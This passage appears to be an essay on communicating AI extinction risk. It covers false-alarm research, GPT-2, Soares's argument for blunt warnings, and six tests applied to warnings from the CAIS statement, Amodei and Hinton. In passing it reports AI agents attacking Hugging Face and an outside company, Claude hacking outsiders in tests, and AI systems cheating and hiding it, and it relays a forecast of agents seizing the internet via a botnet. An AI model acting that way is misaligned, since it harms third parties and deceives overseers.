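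Silence can also reduce a speaker's credibility. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to say that they would take cover. Both false alarms and storms that arrived without a warning contributed to that distrust. In an online experiment that Nautilus describes, participants spent less on protection when forecasts often gave false alarms. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, participants spent more, regardless of the forecast, because they had stopped believing predictions of safety.

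Repeated false alarms probably reduce trust somewhat, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and it isn't clear that warning less often helps. The research applies to AI only in part. People in tornado country know that some warnings come true because they have seen the damage, but nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. So it is more important for speakers to be right about smaller predictions that people can check, such as whether AI agents will escape from test environments.

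The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to take precautions, and warnings worked best when they included a probability. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that agencies can limit scepticism by being open with the public. If no disaster happens, someone who said that everybody would be dead by 2030 will have been proved wrong, but someone who gave a 10 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, and explained why, will not.

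### The staged release of GPT-2

Many people came to regard one famous warning about AI as a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, and said it would withhold the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The company released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

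Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get publicity, and the episode still comes up whenever an AI company calls a new model dangerous. Others thought OpenAI was right to practise caution on a fairly harmless program before anyone had built a harmful one. The lack of misuse can't settle the argument, because we would expect it whether the program was never dangerous or the delay in releasing it gave people time to prepare. It is also unclear whether OpenAI lost much credibility with lawmakers, since in 2023 American senators invited its chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the dangers of AI. The warning was about fake text, so we can learn little from it about how people would treat someone who had wrongly predicted extinction.

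### Soares's case for speaking bluntly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, MIRI's president Nate Soares (2025) argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If someone mentions extinction with visible embarrassment, the listener concludes that it is an embarrassing thing to believe, while a speaker who treats it as an obvious and serious threat is more likely to get a serious answer. Soares also thinks that people who worry about AI talk as if their view were fringe, even though Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field share their concern.

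Soares argues that when people campaign on problems they think secondary to extinction, such as job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use, their arguments tend to sound slightly wrong, and listeners notice. He makes this case in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He also says that officials are readier to hear about extinction than campaigners assume, that remedies for fake videos won't stop anyone from building a machine that kills everybody, and that there may be no time to lead people gradually from small dangers to large ones.

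Soares's favourite example is a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but they held back, and the boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until they wiped out humanity, and he thought this could start within three years.

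Soares's position is less extreme than the book's title suggests. He uses "cowardice" to mean hiding what one believes is the main danger, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash. A speaker can politely tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree, name the danger plainly, and work with him on whatever they do agree about. The mathematics student of 2010 complained mostly about boasting. The student and Soares could both be right, since a speaker can be modest about himself and blunt about the danger.

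### Who praised the book

Soares's main evidence is the praise that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* received from people who read it before publication. He is candid about how he and Yudkowsky collected it:

| People approached | Response, as Soares describes it |
|---|---|
| Celebrities, by unsolicited email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Many said they don't endorse books, and several offered interviews instead |
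| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some gave private praise |
| About seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one had no time |
| Well-known people reached through distant acquaintances | Almost all reacted favourably, and most gave an endorsement |

The result for national security professionals is striking, but even if Soares had picked the seven at random, five out of seven would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 29 to 96 per cent. He did not pick them at random, and a busy person who agrees to read a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably already curious about the subject. The groups that mostly declined also matter most, since elected officials make the laws and people who work in AI know the technology best. Some may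 have thought the book was wrong, while others may have agreed with it but feared for their reputations, which would support the argument from credibility.

A commenter replied that the endorsements would be surprising however carefully someone had selected them, because one usually can't find such people at all. The endorsements do show that some prominent people are willing to support a frightening claim. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank, and Fiona Hill, who served on the White House National Security Council, endorsed a book that predicts the end of humanity, and they must have thought their reputations would survive it. But the endorsements don't show how common this attitude is.

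The most interesting comment comes from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the American military's AI centre. He wrote that he doubted AI would lead to extinction, but that his doubt might be a failure of imagination and the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. According to the 2010 argument, people who doubt the main claim would think less of the speaker and the cause. Shanahan didn't react that way. He is only one man, and he had agreed to comment, but his response shows that listeners can doubt a claim without dismissing the person who makes it.

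### Objections from Soares's readers

A commenter who also speaks to officials thought that treating a claim as obvious was a mistake when the listener doesn't find it obvious, because the listener will wonder whether the speaker thinks him an idiot and will feel less free to ask for reasons. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He wanted people who argue among themselves about whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent to remember that they agree the situation is reckless, and to say so. But one person who holds the lower figure replied that he couldn't honestly tell the public that AI development should simply stop, because some ways of stopping it might make matters worse. Soares's advice therefore suits people who are confident about both the danger and the remedy.

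Another reader warned that people may dismiss a frightening claim because it sounds like a Pascal's mugging. Soares agreed that appeals to tiny chances do damage, but he blamed them on timid speakers who believe the chance is large and call it tiny to sound reasonable. He went too far in saying that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is small. A commenter named a well-known critic whose estimate, as the commenter remembered it, was about 1 per cent.

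A third reader doubted that many people would respond to talk of a machine taking the planet apart, and suggested starting with job losses, faked videos and the concentration of power. Trippenbach and colleagues recommended something similar after their survey of messages. A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a protest group, answered that he had once agreed but had changed his mind. PauseAI had persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to AI to share its material, but nobody joined PauseAI as a result. Its campaigns about copyright also got little attention. He now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. The artists may have ignored PauseAI for other reasons, but unlike most people who recommend the milder approach, he had tried it.

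The longest dispute concerned SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened human extinction and to design the bill around that threat. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid. In his view, politicians took it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, because people trying to prevent human extinction would have asked for more than annual reports.

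Soares admits that the veto was consistent with both views and so doesn't show which is right. A commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass but to do more good for public debate. This is a large concession, because the drafters wanted a law, and his advice may well be bad for someone who wants one this year.

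The effect of bluntness is also hard to separate from that of timing. AI improved quickly between 2023 and 2025, and one commenter thought this explained almost all of the change in politicians' attitudes. Soares replied that officials had already been receptive in the summer of 2023. His friend, though impressed by the endorsements, pointed out that bluntness might have worked in 2025 but not in 2023.

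### Leaving things out and lying

Soares calls it dishonest to campaign on job losses when one's real worry is extinction. That judgment is too hasty, because restraint is different from dishonesty, though it can lead to it.

Suppose a researcher who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone testifies to a committee about biological weapons. If she answers the committee's questions without mentioning extinction, she has left something out, but nobody will take her testimony for a complete list of her fears. She might also spend most of her time on weapons because the committee can do something about them. That emphasis is honest if she believes the danger from weapons is serious.

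If a member then asks what worries her most about AI, she can no longer leave out extinction without misleading him. She also can't say that the chance of losing control of AI is tiny but worth preparing for, because she doesn't believe it is tiny. Saying "even if you think the chance is very small" is less clearly misleading because it doesn't state her own estimate, but most listeners would assume that she also thought the chance was small. The British officials who said beef was safe similarly misled people by leaving out half of their advisers' view.

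A speaker who tones down a frightening claim to protect her credibility with a committee can test whether she is being honest by imagining that its members later read her private estimate. If they would feel that she had answered a different question, she has only shown restraint. If they would feel tricked, she has been dishonest and has given them good reason to doubt everything else she told them. She could then lose more credibility than if she had made the frightening claim.

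Whether a frightening claim is honest depends on whether the speaker believes it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they can honestly use it. One commenter who had preordered the book said he did not think the title was true. If he repeated it to get attention, he would be exaggerating. Another said he believed that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. That claim is less frightening than the title, but he is not holding anything back, because it is all he believes.

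### Alarm in politics since 2025

American politicians have given warnings about AI a mixed reception. Vice-President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would set the United States behind China. But after Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI began to get out of control, and he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was set on a race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance had discussed the real problem at all.

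Politicians who oppose regulation seem to attack even people who speak mildly. SB 1047 barely alluded to extinction, and its critics still accused its supporters of holding back American industry. Jack Clark of Anthropic called himself an optimist in the essay that led David Sacks to accuse the company of fear-mongering. If opponents will attack mild speakers anyway, restraint does less to protect a speaker's credibility than its advocates assume. It might still help with undecided people.

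The public is more worried than these politicians. One of Soares's commenters cited a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12 per cent disagreed. However, people risk nothing by agreeing with a survey statement, and legislators seem to think it is risky to agree publicly. When Soares wrote in mid-2025, several members of Congress had praised the book to him in private, but none would endorse it.

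Incidents may persuade policymakers more than forecasts do. Soares himself says that stories about AI systems cheating and then hiding it impress legislators at least as much as improvements in what AI can do. Australia's government began to consider a reporting law after the Medicare breach, without first having to accept any prediction about extinction.

Alarm can also turn into hostility towards particular people. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter urged others to call the people who build advanced AI evil, and to shame and ostracise them. He argued that nobody will believe a threat to their children is real if the people warning of it stay friendly with the people causing it. An AI safety researcher at OpenAI replied that such tactics would not work on him, and that comparisons with Nazis in the discussion made him less willing to talk. He thought radicals often set back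 their own causes. Soares, who was moderating, allowed discussion of whether it is cowardly not to call such work evil, but discouraged debate about whether the people doing it are evil.

In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it remained committed to non-violence. Warnings of extinction can give people a motive for violence, since someone who believes a company is about to kill his family has a reason to attack it. But millions of people have heard the same warnings and threatened nobody, and one man's behaviour may have many causes, so it is hard to say whether the warnings led to this threat. Speakers who want to reduce the risk of violence can condemn it plainly and avoid calling individual employees murderers, without changing their estimate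 of the danger from AI.

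## How a warning can be judged

Suppose an engineer thinks the dam above a village has a one in ten chance of failing this week. She expects people to ignore those odds, so she tells them it will certainly fail. Everybody leaves, and the dam fails two days later.

Her warning worked about as well as it could have, because nobody drowned, but it wasn't truthful. Although the dam did fail, she had claimed to know that it would when the chance was only one in ten. She also treated the villagers badly. Whether to leave home over that risk was their decision, and she made it for them by giving them false odds. Giving the real odds would have been accurate and fair, but some of the villagers might have stayed and drowned.

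People who disagree about AI warnings are often judging them by different standards. A critic who complains of fear-mongering usually means that the speaker is manipulating the audience, so replying that the danger is real doesn't address the complaint. A warning's effect is the hardest standard to apply, because it can't be known before the warning is given and depends heavily on luck.

### What specialists in risk communication recommend

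In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described how the aims of his field had changed over twenty years. Specialists began by thinking they only had to get the numbers right. When that didn't settle public disputes, they tried telling people the numbers, then explaining them, then pointing out that people already accepted similar risks, then arguing that the benefits made the risk worth taking. Later they tried treating people with respect, and finally as partners. Fischhoff thought each step added to the earlier ones without replacing them, so consulting the public politely is no use if the numbers are wrong.

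*Improving Risk Communication* (1989) is a report by the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. It describes risk communication as an exchange in which experts also listen. The exchange succeeds if people come to understand the issues better and feel adequately informed, within the limits of what anyone knows, even if they don't agree with the expert or do as the expert wishes. By this standard, the engineer at the dam failed, although everyone obeyed her. An honest engineer would have succeeded even with the villagers who stayed, as long as they understood the odds.

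In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that listeners should aim to place their trust well rather than to trust more, because it is a mistake to trust people who don't deserve it. To judge a speaker, they need information they can assess. Simply publishing more information doesn't help. An AI company could release 300 pages about a model's safety and leave an ordinary reader no better able to tell whether the conclusion is right.

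In a 2020 article in the journal Nature, the journalist Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues gave five rules for experts. Experts should inform people and not try to persuade them, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainty, say how good the evidence is, and deal with misinformation before it spreads. False balance means giving two views equal time when the evidence strongly favours one.

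Peter Sandman, an American consultant, separates hazard, meaning how much harm a risk is likely to do, from outrage, meaning how upset people are about it. A small risk can infuriate people if a company they distrust imposes it on them, while a large and familiar one, such as driving, hardly bothers them. When the hazard is small and the outrage large, Sandman advises calming people by dealing with whatever has made them angry. He advises helping frightened people cope and act when both are large, and making people more concerned when the hazard is large and they are indifferent. The engineer at the dam was in this last situation, so by Sandman's advice she was right to set out to alarm people, but she could have done so without lying.

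### Where the recommendations conflict

Anyone who sets out to raise concern is trying to persuade, which Blastland and his colleagues tell experts not to do. Advice to raise concern conflicts with theirs less than it seems to, because the two suit different speakers. A panel that reviews evidence for a government is useful only while people believe it isn't campaigning, whereas an open campaigner deceives nobody by campaigning. But many of the best-known people who warn about AI are both scientists and campaigners, and their listeners can't always tell which role they are speaking in. Such speakers can at least state what they know separately from what they want done about it.

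A bigger problem with applying Sandman's scheme to AI is that people have to know how large the hazard is before they can use it. If one person puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and another puts it at one in ten thousand, both can follow Sandman faithfully, yet the first will try to warn a public they see as complacent and the second will try to calm a public they see as hysterical.

Public feeling also changes faster than the advice. In September 2026 ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion, credited the attack on Hugging Face with getting the public's attention after years of talk about extinction had failed to. One speaker, the writer Jasmine Sun, said that Americans who were already angry about data centres had allied with people who worried about AI safety. If she is right, and the hazard is as large as those worried people believe, Sandman would now recommend telling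 frightened people what to do rather than alarming them further.

O'Neill's demand is hard to meet in a short warning, because evidence that a listener can assess takes pages and most people will read only a sentence. Writers can solve much of this problem by linking the sentence to the full evidence. The National Research Council's standard is similarly hard to meet in an emergency, when people have to act before everyone understands the danger. There is time to explain a danger that is years away, but there may not be if it is weeks away. Soares's case for candour fits the Council's standard fairly well, because people can't understand a speaker's view of a danger if the speaker hides that view.

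### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Speakers often leave out their doubts because they expect audiences to trust them less for mentioning them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 participants, one of them run on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, presented alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that the true figure might be higher or lower. Those who were shown the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly when the uncertainty was expressed in words and hardly at all when it was given as a range.

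Other researchers have found that the kind of uncertainty a speaker admits matters. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the experiments in 2020 and concluded that error ranges and probabilities did not harm a message and sometimes helped it, while news that experts disagreed tended to hurt it. In a 2019 study of forecasts of rising seas, Lauren Howe and colleagues found that Americans trusted scientists more when the scientists gave a best and a worst case. That gain in trust disappeared when the scientists added that storms made the full damage impossible to predict.

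That is a problem for honest warnings about AI, because experts disagree and nobody can put firm limits on the damage. How people react to an unemployment figure that might be off by a few per cent is a poor guide to how they will react to Robin Hanson's range of 1 to 50 per cent.

Claudia Schneider and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who were told the evidence for a COVID-19 precaution was of low quality trusted the information less than people who were told nothing about its quality. Candour reduced trust, as it should have, because weak evidence deserves less trust. Someone who hides the weakness keeps trust that the audience would withdraw if they knew about it.

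Hiding doubt can also damage trust later. In a 2022 experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, people in Britain read an official announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, which either presented the figure as certain or included the uncertainties. They then read that the vaccine worked less well than hoped. Trust fell further among those who had read the certain version. Forecasts about AI will often need correcting, so this result is probably more relevant to them than the small initial losses are.

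### Six tests

These standards and experiments suggest six questions to ask of any frightening message.

1. **Is the claim accurate?** A listener should compare it with what anyone could have known at the time, not with what happened later. The engineer at the dam fails this test although the dam broke.
2. **Does the speaker state a degree of confidence, and is it calibrated?** Listeners can judge calibration from the speaker's smaller predictions. The number should also mean what it appears to mean. Some people say "5 per cent" when they only mean that they can't rule something out, and the same people might have said 0.1 per cent with as much reason.
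3. **Can the hearer check it?** This is O'Neill's demand. A source that doesn't depend on the speaker is best.
4. **Does it say what can be done?** This is the efficacy that Witte's model calls for. The answer has to be true, and "nobody knows yet" is acceptable if nobody does.
5. **Is the request proportionate?** What the speaker asks for should match the probability, the size of the harm and the cost of acting. The British advertising code makes a similar demand when it forbids causing fear without a justifiable reason.
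6. **Does the speaker disclose any interests?** An interest tells the listener how much checking the claim needs.

Adding up the passes would be a mistake, because a false claim is still false when it comes with a sensible request and a full list of the speaker's shareholdings. Accuracy comes first. The other five matter most when listeners can't judge a claim's accuracy on their own, which is nearly always the case with AI.

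Listeners can also undermine the second test. If they routinely halve the estimates of people who worry about AI, a speaker who believes 10 per cent will be tempted to say 20, and listeners who discover this will start dividing by four. Speakers can best protect against this by giving reasons along with the number, so that listeners can judge those reasons as well as the speaker's temperament.

### Three warnings

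The Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, published the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. The one-sentence statement holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred scientists and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A short introduction explained that people found it hard to voice such concerns and that the signatures would show how many shared them.

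Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons why his industry should slow down. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which has sped up progress sharply since the summer. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a large group of agents could behave. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaves no better could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

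Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, spoke to members of Congress the same month. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged the briefing for 16 September with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Because it was private, the public can judge only what reporters learned about it. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), citing an NBC News report, quotes him as saying that lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control "unless we do something".

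| Test | Statement on AI Risk | Amodei's essay | Hinton's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate? | Mostly. It is a judgement about priorities, and a median estimate of 5 per cent among researchers that year supports it | Yes on the attack, which METR investigated. Unproven on the botnet | Partly. Forecasts have moved closer, but surveyed researchers' midpoint was 2042, not "a few years" |
| Confidence stated and calibrated? | No. It gives no probability, and the signatories' own estimates differed | Partly. He gives dates and calls the forecast a worry, but attaches no probability to it | Partly. He hedges the deadline but not the loss of control |
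| Can the hearer check it? | The names, yes. It gives no evidence | Mostly. He links to METR, but relies on AI companies for the claim that progress has sped up | Hardly. The quoted remarks cite no source |
| What can be done? | It doesn't say | Three steps, one of which Anthropic is taking | "Slow down", with no measure named |
| Proportionate? | Yes. It asks for attention and commits nobody to a costly measure | Probably. He wants slower progress, not a halt | Unclear, since slowing down could mean weeks or years |
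| Interests disclosed? | Mostly. The signatories appear with their employers | Partly. The introduction mentions commercial pressure but not the planned share sale | Mostly. He left Google in 2023, which is well known |

The Statement does badly on three tests because it was meant to show that alarm about extinction was respectable, and including any probability, evidence or proposed law would have lost it signatures. Readers could learn one checkable fact from it, that these particular people were worried. That was worth knowing in 2023, but it is much less useful to someone who already knows it and wants to find out whether the signatories are right.

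Amodei's botnet forecast is hard to check, even by waiting. If no harm occurs, that could mean either that the danger was never real or that the warning worked, as with GPT-2. He could make the forecast easier to check by naming a result that would count against it, such as agents failing to take over a large simulated network by a given date.

His forecast was conditional on future agents being about as badly aligned as those in July. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported the dates and the internet takeover but left out that condition. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* wrongly described the attack as an incident in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face. The essay links to METR, where readers can check what happened, but people who read only the news may not know there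 is anything to correct.

Amodei is unusually specific about what can be done. He proposes that outside evaluators get desks, badges and laptops in AI companies, that the American government let rival companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law, and that democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The later steps are less certain to work. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground ones because nobody could detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. Limiting how fast AI improves itself would also require a way to measure that speed, which no one has built.

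Whether the request is proportionate depends partly on how much harm a delay would do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, an extra year or two would mean a great many deaths, and a complete case for pacing has to weigh them against the lives it might save. In his favour, he had set a threshold for evidence in advance, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He asked for more action once he thought that evidence had come, though he was also the judge of whether it had.

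The January essay also had a rule about tone. Amodei wanted people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both treating disaster as inevitable and using language that recalls religion or science fiction. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi objected that the word was a slur that lowered the standing of anyone more worried than Amodei. Eight months later, Amodei himself described a "fanatically devoted collective" of agents that might seize the internet. The six tests leave out tone with good reason, since a sentence can sound like science fiction and still be a fair summary of an incident report.

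Amodei's interests matter because his company was about to sell shares to the public, and a warning about powerful AI may attract investors. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that readings of the essay ranged from a marketing ploy to a plan that didn't go nearly far enough. He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which took it for an attempt to hold back China's AI. That reaction is a serious drawback. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a race between two countries in which the one that is behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it runs short of chips. If the model is right, a warning that Beijing believed would do more than an embargo, and Beijing is unlikely to believe one that comes with a call for tighter export controls.

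The essay has been fairly effective on its easiest point, admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised within days to admit them too, and according to thezvi's *AI #188*, the accord that technology executives signed at the White House later that month also called for them. But Trump rejected the slowdown itself. It is hard to say how much of this Amodei caused, because the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation had already changed the mood.

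Hinton's comparison with Chernobyl is the most vivid phrase in the three messages and the easiest to misread. The 1986 reactor explosion killed about thirty people within months and drove more than 100,000 from their homes, whereas nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. The word "little" is therefore an important qualification. The comparison works if he meant an accident that reveals a design fault, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a measure of harm.

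His confidence is also hard to judge. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* gives his odds of AI wiping out humanity as 10 to 20 per cent. A senator who heard only that AI "is going to get out of control unless we do something" would probably guess a much higher figure. Both statements can be true, because the 10 to 20 per cent may allow for people doing something. But a listener can't work that out from the remark, and he could have added the odds in a few seconds.

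Hinton named no law, at least in the remarks that reached the press, although the senators in his audience could have acted on one. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* lists two proposals that were already in circulation. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted to require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off a dangerous system. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and halt advanced development until safety rules existed. These proposals differ enormously in cost, and a legislator can't tell from "we need to slow down" which of them the evidence supports. The senators in the room could ask Hinton, so his remarks may have passed tests for them that they fail for everyone else.

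### Reassurance under the same tests

A claim that people are safe can do as much harm as a false alarm, as the British beef campaign and the L'Aquila earthquake showed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers some reassurance along with his warning. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train their systems, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong, so the chance of disaster isn't fixed as it is in a roll of dice. He writes that no one can reduce the risks to zero, but that with the right choices "we can make them very small".

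The first part is surely accurate, since careless builders are more dangerous than careful ones. The second part is a forecast, and the blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. The blogger grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but doubts that the same methods will control much more capable ones.

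The passage does poorly on confidence, because "very small" could mean almost anything. A 1 per cent chance of extinction sounds very small to many people, and with 8.3 billion people alive it amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Amodei also doesn't say how likely the right choices are. Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent if companies and governments choose well and 20 per cent if they choose badly, and the chance that they choose well is one half. The overall risk is then

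0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.05%.

Amodei's sentence would be true, and the danger would still be about one in ten. The same figures would justify his September warning. His two essays are therefore consistent, but a reader who saw only one could come away frightened or reassured, depending on which one it was.

He does better on what can be done, since he proposes principles for legislation and treats them as a minimum. That request is also proportionate if the risk depends on people's choices. An outsider can check whether a company follows a safety procedure, but not yet whether following it makes the risk small. He also needs the claim that it does, because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI carefully to set an example makes sense only if careful building works. He may have good reasons for believing it, but readers should ask to see them.

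Anthropic had already been criticized for a more specific reassurance. After its model Claude hacked outsiders during tests, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes the sentence from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who noted that Anthropic later walked the letter back. The weak point is "rather than", because one explanation doesn't exclude the other. A badly set up test may explain how an AI system reached a stranger's computer, but the system may also have had a tendency to attack things it should have left alone. The letter reassured legislators about that possibility, and the company evidently came to think it had claimed too much.

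Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, gives a broader reassurance. According to thezvi's account in *AI #188*, he regards AI safety as an engineering problem and expects the companies to solve it. He has a financial interest in this view, because those companies buy his chips, and his only argument is an analogy with his own industry, where a product has to work every time. But unlike most people who offer reassurance, he also favours strict safety measures if the companies turn out to be unable to solve the problem. That gives listeners a condition to watch for, though it would be more useful if he said what failure would look like, and whether 700 agents attacking an outside company was an example of it.
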